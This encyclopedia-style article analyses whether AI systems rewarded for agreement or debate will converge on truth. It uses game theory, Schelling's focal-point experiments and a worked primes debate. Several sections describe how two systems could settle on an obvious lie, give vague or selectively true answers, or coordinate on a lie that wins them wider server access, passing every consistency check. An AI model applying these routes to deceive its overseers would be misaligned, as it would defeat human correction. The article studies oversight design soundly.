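# Truth as a focal point in games between AI systems and overseers

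## Oversight games and focal points

Truth as a focal point is an argument in AI safety about how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Some proposals use a game in which two systems argue against each other in front of a person, or a person rewards them when their separate answers match. The people behind these proposals hope that the players will end up answering honestly, and the argument gives one reason they might. Systems that cannot talk to each other have no way to agree on a particular lie, but the truth is consistent and each can reach it alone, so it looks like the obvious answer to settle on. Judging this argument takes a few ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

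The overseer is the person, or the weaker but trusted AI model, that has to reward or accept an AI system's answers without knowing the right ones. For example, an engineer might ask an AI system which of four recent changes to a large program caused a fault. If she could trace the fault herself, she could reward only correct answers. When the program is too large for that, she can only reward answers that look right to her, so the system learns to produce those. If she also asks a second system, she still can't tell whether either answer is correct, but she can see whether the two differ and hear one system's objections to the other's answer.

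An overseer who cannot reward AI systems directly for correctness can instead reward something she can observe. She can reward the systems for agreeing with each other. Peer prediction is a related but more careful method, which scores an answer by how well it helps predict other participants' answers. She can also use debate, in which two systems argue for different answers and she decides which one wins. In each case, a system's reward depends on what the other system does, which makes the arrangement a game.

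### Games and equilibria

A game has players, a set of strategies open to each player, and a payoff, which is the number each player receives for any given combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete rule for playing, so "always say A" counts as one, and so does "work out the answer and report it". An equilibrium (in full a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In symbols, write u_i for player i's payoff, s_i for that player's strategy and s_−i for everyone else's. The starred strategies form an equilibrium if

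u_i(s_i*, s_−i*) ≥ u_i(s_i, s_−i*)

for every player i and every alternative s_i. Only one player moves at a time in this definition. Two players may both prefer some other equilibrium and still have no reason, individually, to leave the one they are in.

An agreement game pays players for giving the same answer. Suppose the engineer asks two AI systems that cannot communicate with each other which of the four changes, A, B, C or D, caused the fault. She pays each system 1 if their answers match and 0 if they differ. Both systems have worked out that change C caused the fault, and both can tell that the engineer suspects B.

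If both systems tell the truth, they match on C and each earns 1. A system that switches to another answer on its own earns 0, so this is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for both systems to always say A, whatever the question, or for both to say whatever the engineer already thinks, which here is B. The payoffs are the same in all three cases, so they don't favor any one equilibrium.

If both systems pick evenly at random among the four options, that is also an equilibrium, but each earns only 1/4 on average. The payoffs therefore give the systems a reason to settle on the same answer, but no reason to prefer any particular one. The number of answer sheets they could settle on grows exponentially with the number of questions. Ten questions with four options each allow 4^10, or 1,048,576, answer sheets. Each is an equilibrium if both systems follow it, but only one is correct.

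An honest system does badly when its partner always says A. On 100 questions whose correct answers are spread evenly across the four letters, two systems that always say A score 100 each. If one of them starts telling the truth, their answers match only when A is correct, and both scores fall to 25.

The tie between truth-telling and "always say A" also depends on both systems knowing every answer. Suppose each system is right 90% of the time, with errors that are independent of the other's and spread evenly over the three wrong options. Two honest systems then match about 81% of the time, while two systems that always say A match every time. If the reward depends only on agreement, honest but imperfect systems get less of it than systems that ignore the question.

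In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The engineer sets up such a game if she has the two systems argue for different answers and moves 1 point of reward from the loser to the winner. A system that notices the other's mistake then earns reward by exposing it, provided the judge can recognise that it is a mistake, whereas in an agreement game it would earn reward by repeating the mistake.

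### Focal points

People often face agreement games and do far better at them than one would predict from the payoffs alone. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes putting a series of puzzles to what he called an unscientific sample of respondents. In the best known, two people must meet in New York City without having been told where, made any prior arrangement, or being able to communicate, and each knows that the other is in the same position. More than half of the respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. When he also asked what time they would meet, nearly all chose noon.

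A focal point, also called a Schelling point, is the option players choose because each expects the others to find it the obvious one. If a husband and wife lose each other in a department store, each tries to go where the other will go, so they look for a place that each can be sure the other sees as obvious. Schelling found focal points in abstract problems too. When he asked people to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 said heads and 6 said tails. Prominence helps make an option focal, and so does being the only one of its kind. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each chose a different one. Schelling acknowledged that the answers were arbitrary, in the sense that "any solution is 'correct' if enough people think so", which should concern anyone who wants to use focal points to find out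 what is true.

*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) turned the informal puzzles into a controlled experiment. Under one instruction, participants could answer open questions however they wished. Under the other, the experimenters also told them that each had a randomly chosen, anonymous partner in the room and should try to give the same answer as that partner. *Common salience* (Geurts, 2015) gives the most common answers to four of the questions.

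| Question | Free answers | Answers with a partner to match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any flower | rose 35.2%, daffodil 13.6%, daisy 10.2% | rose 66.7%, daisy 13.3%, daffodil 6.7% |
| Any year | 1971 8.0%, 1990 6.8%, 2000 6.8% | 1990 61.1%, 2000 11.1%, 1969 5.6% |
| Any colour | blue 38.6%, red 33.0%, green 12.5% | red 58.9%, blue 27.8% |
| Any positive number | 7 11.4%, 2 10.2%, 10 5.7%, 1 4.5% | 1 40.0%, 7 14.4%, 10 13.3%, 2 11.1% |

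The year question shows the effect most clearly. When people had no partner to match, their answers varied widely, and many named the year of their birth. When they were trying to match a partner, most named 1990, the year of the experiment. Two people drawn at random from those trying to match would have named the same year nearly 40% of the time, compared with well under 10% for those who were not.

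The colour and number questions matter more for oversight because having to match changed which answer was most common. The most common colour was blue when people chose freely but red when they had to match, and the share choosing the number 1 rose from 4.5% to 40%. People gave the answer they expected from someone else instead of the one they would have chosen for themselves. None of these questions has a correct answer, though, so the experiment is evidence that people can converge without talking, but it gives no evidence about whether they would converge on the truth if there were one.

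A focal point need not be the equilibrium with the highest payoff. When interests do not conflict and one equilibrium gives everyone a higher payoff than the rest, people usually find it, and the higher payoff itself makes it stand out. But when Schelling asked people to name an amount of money, which they would receive if they all named the same one, the most popular answer was $1,000,000, though any larger sum would have paid more. Of the 41 people asked, 12 gave that answer and all but three named a power of ten. In another puzzle, matching on heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, while matching on tails paid A $2 and B $3. Heads was chosen by 16 of the 22 people in A's position and 15 of the 22 in B's, even though B would have received more from matching on tails.

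A focal point is also different from a convention, which is a regularity that a group already follows, such as driving on the right. Drivers keep to the right because they have seen other drivers do it, but a focal point can work the first time, even between strangers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophical accounts agree that conventions are "up to us", meaning that neither human nor non-human nature settles them. We can't choose which change caused the engineer's fault. Two systems that both answer C after tracing the fault are therefore not following a convention, but they would be if they both answered A because earlier rounds of training had rewarded it.

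Conventions can create focal points, which then change when the conventions do. Schelling told the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond why people he asked in the 1950s chose Grand Central as a place to meet in New York. He was teaching at Yale, and most students in New England were at single-sex colleges. Couples met in New York because it was convenient for both, and all the trains went to Grand Central. He said that students he asks now almost never give that answer.

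One of his puzzles comes close to the third equilibrium in the engineer's game, where both systems repeat what she already thinks. A man loses $16 and another man finds it. They can't agree on a reward, so each must write down his claim in private, and if the claims add up to more than $16, both get nothing. A respected mediator with no power to enforce his suggestion then tells each of them separately that $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder would be reasonable. All 15 participants, 8 as owner and 7 as finder, wrote down the mediator's figures. An overseer whose opinion both AI systems can guess is in much the same position as the mediator, even if she doesn't intend to be.

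### What "focal" means for a trained model

Schelling was writing about people, who think about one another. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) extends the idea to machines by defining a salience function S, which gives each equilibrium e a score S(e) of zero or more for how strongly it stands out to a player. The focal point is the equilibrium with the highest score. For all players to share a single focal point, their scores must at least agree on which equilibrium ranks highest, and the players must break ties in the same way. In the engineer's game, truth is focal if "both say C" has the highest score for both systems. The engineer can't observe these scores directly, and the payoffs don't determine them.

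In a trained model, the scores could come from reasoning. The model predicts what another system answering the same question is likely to say, and perhaps what that system will expect of it, and answers accordingly, like the husband in the department-store example. The argument that truth is focal usually assumes something like this.

They could also come from training, without either system reasoning about the other. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers and tends to give the most probable one. If the same model answers a question twice and always takes the most likely answer, the two runs will match, whether the answer is correct or absurd. Training on the agreement reward can then entrench whichever answer was slightly ahead at the start. Suppose both systems begin by answering A 40% of the time and C 35% of the time. Answering A then earns an average reward of 0.40,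 and answering C earns 0.35. Reinforcement learning makes an output more likely the more reward it earns, so it will push both systems towards A, and the gap will widen as they move. If the starting figures were swapped, the same process would end at C.

Aharon and colleagues ran more than 20 language models on 28 multiple-choice coordination questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The questions came with three instructions: pick an answer, guess what a random partner would pick, or try to coordinate with the partner. The models matched one another more than people did when told to pick an answer. Their advantage shrank under the other two instructions, which call for thinking about a partner, and people clearly beat them on the Nottingham questions.

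More reasoning did not improve matching, and sometimes made it worse, for GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, two open models from OpenAI that can reason at low, medium or high effort. The larger model often wrote long rationales that ended in a rule such as "take the first option". The experimenters had shuffled the order of the options, so this rule would not reliably produce the same answer twice. (If both players see the same order, the rule works perfectly, because it is then the strategy "always say A".) For these two models and this kind of question, matching seems to come more from training, which makes some answers likely, than from models reasoning their way to a shared answer. More reasoning might help on questions with a correct answer, because it could bring both systems closer to the same fact.

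Models from the same family matched each other substantially more often, because their outputs were less varied. An overseer who asks two closely related models can therefore expect them to agree often for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right. A prompt asking for the option most salient to humans had little effect, but one asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised matching among a mixed group of models to the human level or above. So the person who writes the prompt can change the focal point, perhaps without noticing.

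### Honest answers and true answers

An answer is honest if it reports what the system believes and true if it is correct, so an answer can be one without the other. Here, what a system "believes" is the answer it would give if it were rewarded only for accuracy. The argument does not depend on whether AI systems have beliefs in any richer sense.

In the engineer's game as it stands, the honest answer is also the true one, because both systems have correctly worked out that C caused the fault, but this could easily change. Suppose a misleading line in the error log convinces both systems that D caused it. Both honestly report D, and the engineer rewards them for matching answers that are wrong. Or suppose both systems believe D caused the fault but say C, because they have learned that she tends to blame the most recent change, which is C. Their answer is true but dishonest, and she has rewarded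 a habit that will mislead her as soon as the most recent change is not the cause.

Overseers want true answers, but a game can influence only what a system reports given its beliefs and, perhaps, how hard it looks before answering. An honest system still reports what it believes. So even if every player is honest, the overseer gets true answers only to the extent that the players' beliefs are correct. The phrase "truth is a focal point" tends to hide this.

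Honest answers also match only when the systems' beliefs match. Suppose the first system correctly works out that change C caused the fault, and knows that the second system is weaker and has almost certainly been misled by the log entry. The second system honestly answers D. The first earns 1 for answering D and 0 for answering C, so it answers D. The engineer sees two matching answers and undoes the wrong change.

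## The argument that honest answers are the natural meeting point

Over ten questions, the engineer's two systems could settle on any of about a million answer sheets. The argument that they will settle on the correct one has five premises:

1. Players earn more when their answers match, or the overseer checks each player's answer against the others'.
2. Each question has one true answer and many false ones.
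3. Each player can find the true answer alone, but players who want to give the same false answer have to arrange it.
4. A true answer fits everything else that is true, so a player who tells the truth has no story to keep up.
5. Each player expects the others to see this and to answer truthfully.

If all five premises hold, each player does best by answering honestly, and the overseer can reward honesty without knowing the right answers. At most, though, the premises show that players will converge on honest answers, which are true only if the players' beliefs are true.

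### Coordination and consistency

Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 support an argument about coordination. Suppose the engineer's first system considers answering D when it knows that C caused the fault. It earns nothing by answering D unless the second system answers D too, and it can't send a message to arrange that. It knows that the second system also traced the fault to C, and that the second system knows the same about it, so it answers C. Zack Davis's essay *Speaking Truth to Power Is a Schelling Point* uses this version of the argument. It describes a focal point as the answer people reach when each asks "What would I do if I were her" and knows that she is asking the same about them. Token-voting oracles, which pay people for reporting an event the way most other voters report it, depend on the same reasoning.

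Premise 4 supports a separate argument about consistency that doesn't need a second player. A system that falsely blames change B may have to explain why the fault existed before change B, and then why the test records confirm this. Each explanation has to fit the earlier ones. A system that truthfully blames change C can answer the same questions by looking at the program.

CeSIA's *Debate*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, applies the consistency argument to two systems arguing in front of a judge. The honest one "finds it easier to maintain a consistent story", and telling the truth might also take less effort, leaving it more capacity to spot flaws in its opponent's case. The chapter lists this advantage among the assumptions behind debate and says researchers are still exploring whether these assumptions hold. It also quotes the central claim of Geoffrey Irving and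 colleagues, who proposed debate as a safety method, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This claim is about what an opponent can show to a judge, though people often confuse it with the consistency argument. An opponent might expose a lie that is easy to keep up, and a lie that is hard to keep up might still win if the judge can't follow the objection.

In *AIs Want to Be Honest*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly extends the consistency argument to what happens inside a language model. He reasons that a model learns from a huge body of text in which true statements support one another. Every map, textbook and novel that treats London as the capital of England strengthens that fact in the model, which can then use it to weigh other claims. A false statement fits badly with the rest, because "Truth itself is a coherent system". Part of his evidence is that Anthropic's model Claude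 describes correct answers as feeling more complete. That is weak evidence, since Claude could be repeating how people write about correct answers. Kelly also grants that models are pulled towards consensus, and that engineers and philosophers had to work hard to make them favour the truth. If so, a popular error repeated across many texts could have the same pull, and models wouldn't necessarily drift towards honesty on their own.

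The two arguments fail under different conditions. If the engineer's systems can send each other messages, they can agree on a lie, so the coordination argument fails, but keeping the lie consistent is as hard as before. If she asks only one question, the systems have no story to keep consistent, so the consistency argument fails. The coordination argument still holds, because their answers to that question have to match. An overseer who relies on "truth is a focal point" therefore needs to know which argument she is relying on. A set of false answers that fit together would defeat premise 4.

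Premise 1 also covers two kinds of game, and players look for a meeting point only in agreement games, where each wants to be where the other is. In a zero-sum game, at least one player wants to be somewhere else. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey co-written by the economist Vincent Crawford, describes a hide-and-seek game that the economist Ariel Rubinstein and the psychologist Amos Tversky used to study this. One person hides a prize in one of four boxes in a row, labelled A, B, A and A, and another opens one box. If hiders choose at random, seekers find the prize 25% of the time. But 37% of hiders and 46% of seekers chose the third box, the A in the middle, and seekers found the prize 32% of the time. The players' shared sense of how the boxes looked helped the seekers at the hiders' expense. So even if truth is the obvious answer to two debaters, the one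 who has to argue against it has no reason to choose it, and honesty would need to win in debate because of what the judge can recognise.

### The arithmetic of independent witnesses

The idea behind premises 2 and 3 is older than AI. In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), the philosopher C. I. Lewis considered several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. None of them would be convincing alone, but their agreement makes the story very likely, because they would be unlikely to tell the same falsehood by chance. The Marquis de Condorcet made a similar argument about juries in 1785. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and they judge independently, a larger jury's majority is more likely to be right than a smaller one's.

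Suppose each of the engineer's two systems is right with probability 0.7, errs independently of the other, and when wrong is equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options. Each wrong option then has probability 0.1.

- Both systems give the true answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.
- Both give the same false answer with probability 3 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.03.
- They disagree with the remaining probability, 0.48.

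They agree on 52% of questions, and when they do, the answer is true with probability 0.49 / 0.52, or about 94%. Each system alone is wrong 30% of the time, but the answers they agree on are wrong only about 6% of the time. The drawback is that the engineer gets no agreed answer to almost half her questions. If she added a third system with the same abilities, all three would give the same answer only about 35% of the time, but that answer would be true about 99% of the time.

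More generally, if each system is right with probability p and there are m equally tempting wrong answers, then

P(true | they agree) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²/m)

Premise 2 concerns m, the number of wrong options. With p at 0.7, an agreed answer to a yes-or-no question, where m is 1, is true only about 84% of the time. With 99 wrong options it is true more than 99.8% of the time. Having more wrong options makes agreement stronger evidence only if the systems' wrong answers are spread across them. Suppose there are three wrong options, but a misleading line in the error log makes each system say D whenever it is wrong. The two systems then agree on D with probability 0.09, and an agreed answer is true about 84% of the time instead of 94%. If they also always make their mistakes on the same questions, an agreed answer is true 70% of the time, the same as one system's answer alone.

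These figures also assume that the systems are trying to answer correctly. An overseer can use Lewis's reasoning to decide how far to trust witnesses who agree, but it doesn't explain why the witnesses would be truthful. That depends on the rewards. If the second system is honest, the first matches it 52% of the time by giving its own best answer and only 16% of the time by giving any particular other answer, so its best reply is to be honest too. But two systems that always answer A match every time, and this calculation gives them no reason to change.

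Systems may not need a prior arrangement to tell the same lie either. If both avoided the truth and picked a false answer at random, they would match a third of the time. But a system trying to match would pick the most obvious lie, as Schelling's respondents picked Grand Central when they had to meet in New York. If both systems know that the engineer suspects B, then B is the obvious lie. The coordination argument depends on systems being able to converge without communicating, and they can do that just as well on a lie that stands out.

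### True answers at different levels of detail

Premise 2 is most plausible when the overseer offers a fixed list of options, as the engineer does. If she asks the open question "What caused the fault?", many answers are true, including "change C", "change C removed a lock that two processes relied on", "a change to the login code" and "one of the four recent changes". Two honest systems could give different true answers and earn nothing if the reward requires identical ones. To match, they have to coordinate on a level of detail as well as on the facts.

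A reward for agreement favours the vaguer levels, because a vague answer is harder to get wrong. Suppose changes A and B affect the payment code while C and D affect the login code. If a system picks the right change 70% of the time and its three possible mistakes are equally likely, it will pick the right part of the program 80% of the time, because one of those mistakes is still in the right part. The table shows how often two such systems match at each level.

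| What both systems report | How often they match | How often a matching answer is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The exact change | 52% | 94% |
| The part of the program | 68% | 94% |
| "One of the four recent changes" | 100% | 100% |
| "I don't know" | 100% | Says nothing about the fault |

"One of the four recent changes" is true and honest, and it earns the full reward, but the engineer already knew it. "I don't know" also earns the full reward, but it is misleading if the system is 70% sure of the answer. The systems can give either answer without looking at the program. Premise 2 contrasts one truth with many lies, but the systems' easiest meeting point may be a useless answer that isn't a lie.

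The engineer could give a larger reward for matching on a detailed answer. For an exact answer to be worth more than "one of the four recent changes", a match on the exact change would have to earn at least 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9, times as much. On a harder question, where each system is right only half the time, they match on the exact change a third of the time, so the reward would have to be three times as large. No single ratio is right for every question, and she usually won't know how hard a question is. A high ratio also gives the systems more reason to match on invented detail. Refusing to accept "I don't know" creates a similar problem, because a system that doesn't know then has to guess, and its best guess is whatever it expects the other system to guess.

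Premise 5 also gets harder to satisfy, because each system has to expect the other to choose the same level of detail. The engineer may think it obvious that she wants the exact change, but it may not be obvious to the systems, since what stands out to language models may not be what stands out to people. Aharon and colleagues give this as a reason why tacit coordination between people and models could fail when they can communicate little. The engineer can solve much of the problem by writing a precise question with a short list of answers. But to write the list she needs to know roughly what the answer might be, and she doesn't know that for the questions she most needs help with.

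### Full candour and everything short of lying

A system can also mislead with true statements by choosing which ones to make. Davis's essay is about this choice. He imagines a coalition whose members want an accurate shared picture of the world but also want grants from an emperor, whose officials turn down groups that seem to believe unflattering things about him. The members speak the truth unless doing so would make it x% harder to win a grant, so a larger x means more honesty. Past that threshold they obfuscate, play dumb and leave things out, though they never lie outright.

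Members decide what x should be using their current picture of the world, which their earlier choices of x have already distorted. Each concession can therefore make the next one look reasonable. Davis argues that a slide like this tends to stop at values that stand out, because members can expect each other to refuse to go further. If no intermediate value stands out, the only two left are telling the whole truth whatever the consequences (x = ∞) and doing anything short of outright lying (x = 0). He suggests that the pull between these two may tend to split coalitions.

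The engineer wants the accurate picture, but she also hands out the grants. Suppose she wrote change C herself and tends to give lower ratings to answers that blame her own work. Two systems that have each settled at x = 0 might both tell her that the error log shows failures in code that change B touched. This is true, but it leads her to investigate the wrong change. Their answers match, and she could check them and find nothing false. By the definition of honesty used so far, it isn't even clear that the systems have been dishonest. Davis's two stable points therefore weaken the argument, even though his essay's title sounds like an endorsement, because they make the most misleading behaviour that still counts as not lying a focal point alongside truth-telling.

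Davis offers no evidence that coalitions behave this way, and one commenter on *Speaking Truth to Power Is a Schelling Point* asked for some. Others thought he had overlooked intermediate positions. One pointed out that American free speech law has many exceptions, and that whether Holocaust denial is among them seems to make little difference to how well the rest of the law holds up. Another argued that the stopping point depends on how much truth the powerful will tolerate, which varies between societies. A third said that almost no organisations exist at either extreme. If these commenters are right, two AI systems could settle at some intermediate level of candour, and the overseer wouldn't know which.

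One objection is especially strong for AI systems. A commenter wrote that he couldn't see how to be fully candid, since he had no time to write down every inconvenient thought and no rule for choosing among them. A system that has read a large program knows far more facts about it than the engineer could ever read, so "tell the whole truth" doesn't pick out one answer for two systems to meet at. The engineer can make the instruction more definite with a rule such as "mention anything that might change which change I undo". Both systems could then aim for the same answer, but only because of the rule, whereas the argument assumes that truth is enough by itself.

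### When players prefer different answers

So far the players have cared only about matching. They may also care about which answer they match on, which affects how well focal points work. Schelling thought they would still work when players' interests conflicted somewhat, because players who badly need to coordinate would accept a smaller share if an obvious cue pointed that way. Most of his respondents did so in the heads-or-tails puzzle with unequal payoffs. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested how far this holds.

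In unpaid pilots, each participant imagined playing with a student at the University of Chicago and chose between going to the Sears Tower and going to the much less famous AT&T Building across the street. In one version, both players would get $100 if they chose the same building and nothing if they didn't. Nine out of ten chose the Sears Tower. In another version, meeting at the Sears Tower would give player 1 $100 and player 2 $101, and meeting at the AT&T Building would give them the reverse. This one-dollar difference reduced the share choosing the Sears Tower to about 60%.

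They then ran a version for real money with abstract labels, X and Y, of which X was the more salient. They paired each participant anonymously with a random classmate. The instructions, which Crawford and colleagues published in a web appendix, included the sentence "It is in the interest of both players to match one another's choices" and, when the payoffs were unequal, showed both players' payoffs next to each option. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* reports the results of both experiments. The last column of the table is the chance that a random player 1 and a random player 2 match, calculated from the other figures. Two players tossing coins would match 50% of the time.

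| Game | Payoffs for a match (less preferred / preferred option) | Player 1 choosing the salient label | Player 2 choosing the salient label | Chance of a match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skyscrapers, unpaid | $100 / $100 | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Skyscrapers, unpaid | $100 / $101 | 61% | 58% | 52% |
| Skyscrapers, unpaid | $100 / $110 | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| X and Y, paid | $5 / $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
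| X and Y, paid | $5 / $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| X and Y, paid | $5 / $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| X and Y, paid | $5 / $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

Matching fell to 38%, below the 50% that players would average by tossing coins, though in theory ten cents should hardly matter. A player who would get $5 for matching on X and $5.10 for matching on Y should still choose X if she thinks there is at least a 50.5% chance that her partner will. Two players who asked what rule would be best for both of them to follow would ignore the ten cents and choose X.

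The size of the difference also changed how players failed to coordinate. When the difference was ten cents, most people in each role chose the option that paid their partner more, but when it was a dollar or more, most chose the option that paid themselves more. Crawford and colleagues explain this with a level-k model, in which players imagine how an unreflective person would choose and then reason only a few steps beyond that. Suppose a player thinks there is a 53% chance that her partner will choose the option that pays the partner more. If her own preferred option pays $5.10 and the other pays $5, choosing her own earns her 0.47 × $5.10, or about $2.40 on average, while choosing her partner's earns her 0.53 × $5, or $2.65. So she chooses her partner's. If her preferred option pays $6, choosing it earns her $2.82 on average, so she chooses that instead. Her partner makes the same calculation,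 so they end up choosing different options in both cases.

Later experiments found that conflict weakens focal points without always destroying them. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019), in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*, had pairs of players claim discs shown on a screen. A pair earned nothing if both claimed the same disc, and players could use a disc's distance from each of them as a hint about who should take it. The researchers expected the hints to work better if players couldn't see each other's payoffs, and so couldn't tell whether they were in conflict. But players who knew only their own payoffs matched no more often, and if anything less often, than when they could see the conflict. When nobody knew the exact payoffs, the hints helped more, but still less than in games with no conflict. Higher stakes don't seem to help when payoffs are unequal. Parravano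 and Poulsen (2015) found that raising them increased matching on the salient label when payoffs were equal, but made no difference when they were unequal.

These experiments used people, mostly playing once, for small sums. AI systems in training would play many times and get feedback, so they might learn to match in games where the participants could not. The results are still a warning about premise 5, because players need more than an answer that is obvious to both. Each must also expect the other not to be drawn away by its own interests, and in these experiments a difference of two percent was enough to upset that expectation.

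### Systems that gain from misleading the overseer

The implication for the engineer depends on whether her two systems gain from the same lie. Suppose the first would benefit if she blamed A and the second would benefit if she blamed B. They are then in the same position as the players who preferred different buildings, and would probably fail to match on either lie. This helps the engineer, because she sees two different answers and knows to look further.

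Two AI systems with opposed interests might even settle on the truth because it favours neither. Isoni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by other researchers, with three options and no salient labels. Matching on the first option paid the players 10 and 9, the second paid them 9 and 10, and the third paid them 9 each. The third option, which favoured neither player, was chosen by 69% of people. When the researchers cut one player's payoff for that option from 9 to 8, only 5.6% chose it. So an honest answer could attract systems with opposed interests, but perhaps only if neither does worse by telling the truth than by going along with the other's lie.

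If both systems gain from the same lie, there is no conflict between them for the overseer to exploit. Suppose both would get wider access to the company's servers if she blamed B. A match on the true answer, C, is worth 1 to each system, and a match on B is worth 1 + g, where g is the value of the extra access. A system that expects the other to tell the truth with probability q, and to say B otherwise, does better with the truth only if

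q > (1 + g) / (2 + g)

If lying brings no gain, the system does better by being honest only when it is more than 50% sure that the other will be honest. If the lie is worth 1.5 times as much as the truth, the system needs to be more than 60% sure, and if the lie is worth four times as much, more than 80%. The other system knows what the lie is worth to both of them, so it needs to be just as sure. Isoni and colleagues note that people usually find the option that pays both of them more, so the reasoning that makes truth focal when the systems care only about matching would then make B focal. Two copies of one model are the most likely to both gain from the same lie, because they would tend to want the same things, and they are also the cheapest second opinion for an overseer to get.

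The engineer and a single system are in a game too. If their interests were completely opposed, its answers would be useless to her. Any answer that helped her would hurt the system, so it would do better to send an uninformative one. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* contrasts this result with practice, where deceptive messages are common and sometimes succeed even between enemies. In 1944 the Allies faked preparations to invade at Calais, and the Germans defended Calais but left Normandy lightly guarded.

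The engineer's interests and a system's are rarely so completely opposed, because she controls part of what the system gets. She can make matching on the truth worth more, or take away whatever the system would gain if she believed the lie. In the example, the second option means making g smaller, which she can do only if she knows that the systems want access to the servers.

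## False answers that pass every consistency check

Premise 4 is that a truthful player has no made-up story to keep consistent. This gives honesty an advantage only where false answers fit together less well than true ones, which depends on what the overseer compares the answers with.

Suppose the engineer asks one system twenty questions about the fault, and it falsely blames change B. She might notice that its answers agree with one another, because it also says that nothing failed before change B. She might ask other copies of the system and get the same twenty answers. Or she might undo change B and see whether the fault goes away. Only the last check tests the program itself. A false story can pass the first two because they only compare answers with other answers.

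Asking more copies of a model is an easy check, but it misses errors that every copy makes. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines these self-consistent errors, in which a language model gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked. Larger models make far fewer errors that vary between attempts, but their self-consistent errors stay about as frequent or become more so, which means that asking again exposes a smaller share of their mistakes. All four types of error detector in the study struggled with self-consistent errors. These errors often differ between models, though, and detection improved when the researchers added evidence from inside a second model.

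### A false total and the number that exposes it

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives an example in which consistency does expose a lie. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. The judge can add, subtract and test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to count all the primes.

Alice states how many primes are in the range and how many of them are in the lower half. Subtraction gives her count for the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob picks one that is. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge tests.

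There are 168 primes up to 1,000, with 95 up to 500 and 73 above. Suppose Alice claims there are 171, with 96 up to 500 and 75 above, because she has wrongly counted three other numbers as primes. One of them is 341. The table shows Bob's choices leading to 341.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1,000 | 171 | 168 |
| 1 to 500 | 96 | 95 |
| 251 to 500 | 43 | 42 |
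| 251 to 375 | 22 | 21 |
| 314 to 375 | 10 | 9 |
| 314 to 344 | 4 | 3 |
| 330 to 344 | 3 | 2 |
| 338 to 344 | 1 | 0 |
| 338 to 341 | 1 | 0 |
| 340 to 341 | 1 | 0 |
| 341 | 1 | 0 |

The judge tests 341, finds that it isn't prime, and Alice loses. She could have put the extra primes elsewhere, but Bob would have found them there too. If she had claimed 168, all her subtotals would have been right and Bob would have had no error to point out. The method is also fast, since ten splits are enough for a range of 1,000 numbers and twenty for a million.

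Alice's figures added up at every step, since 96 and 75 make 171, and 53 (her correct count up to 250) and 43 make 96. So the judge never caught her in a contradiction. The arithmetic only forced her to commit to one number, which the judge then had to check some other way.

### The same debate with a flawed test

The judge could instead use a test that counts 2 as prime, and counts any other number n as prime if 2^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by n. By Fermat's little theorem, every odd prime passes, so the test never rejects a prime. But it also accepts some composite numbers, such as 341, which is 11 × 31. Since 2^10 is 1,024, or 3 × 341 + 1, it leaves remainder 1 when divided by 341. 2^340 is (2^10)^34, so it also leaves remainder 1. The only other composite numbers up to 1,000 that pass are 561 and 645.

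Those are the three extra numbers in Alice's total. When Bob leads the judge down to 341, that number passes the judge's check, and Alice wins. The same happens with 561 and 645. The false total of 171 therefore passes every check the judge can run.

Alice can lose if she honestly claims the true total, 168. Bob can object that her count of 95 for the lower half is one too low and narrow the debate to 341. Alice says that 341 isn't prime, but it passes the judge's test, so she loses. With this judge, 171 is the only total that Bob can't defeat, so training on the judge's decisions would push both systems towards it. If they also believe in the test, 171 is their honest answer.

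The judge would probably not discover the flaw by trying out the test. More than 11 billion odd numbers below 25 billion aren't prime, and only 21,853 of them pass. A judge who tried the test on a few thousand random numbers from that range would almost certainly see no mistakes.

Bob can still correct the judge by pointing out that 341 = 11 × 31. Mathematicians call a fact like this a witness, because anyone can use it to confirm that a number isn't prime without trusting whoever supplied it. The judge can check the multiplication and learn that Alice's claim is false and that the test is unreliable. An honest Alice can defend 168 in the same way. The judge can safely accept such evidence from either side, since no prime is the product of two smaller whole numbers.

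This works only if the rules count the factors as proof that a number isn't prime, even when it passes the test. Otherwise Bob loses however good his evidence is. He also has to know the factors. He may be able to tell that a very large number isn't prime without being able to find them, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover two large primes from their product. And he needs a reason to speak up, which he has in a zero-sum game but not in an agreement game.

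### Relabelled truths, rival theories and protected premises

Alice's 171 is the correct answer to a different question, namely how many numbers up to 1,000 pass the judge's test. It is an example of a rival theory that fits the checks. The engineer could meet the same problem. Suppose she has to restart the server whenever she undoes a change, and a restart clears the fault for a few hours. She undoes change B, the fault goes away, and she concludes that the system was right to blame B. But the fault would also have gone away if she had undone A or D. Repeating this check won't help. She needs a check for which the theories predict different results, such as restarting the server without undoing anything.

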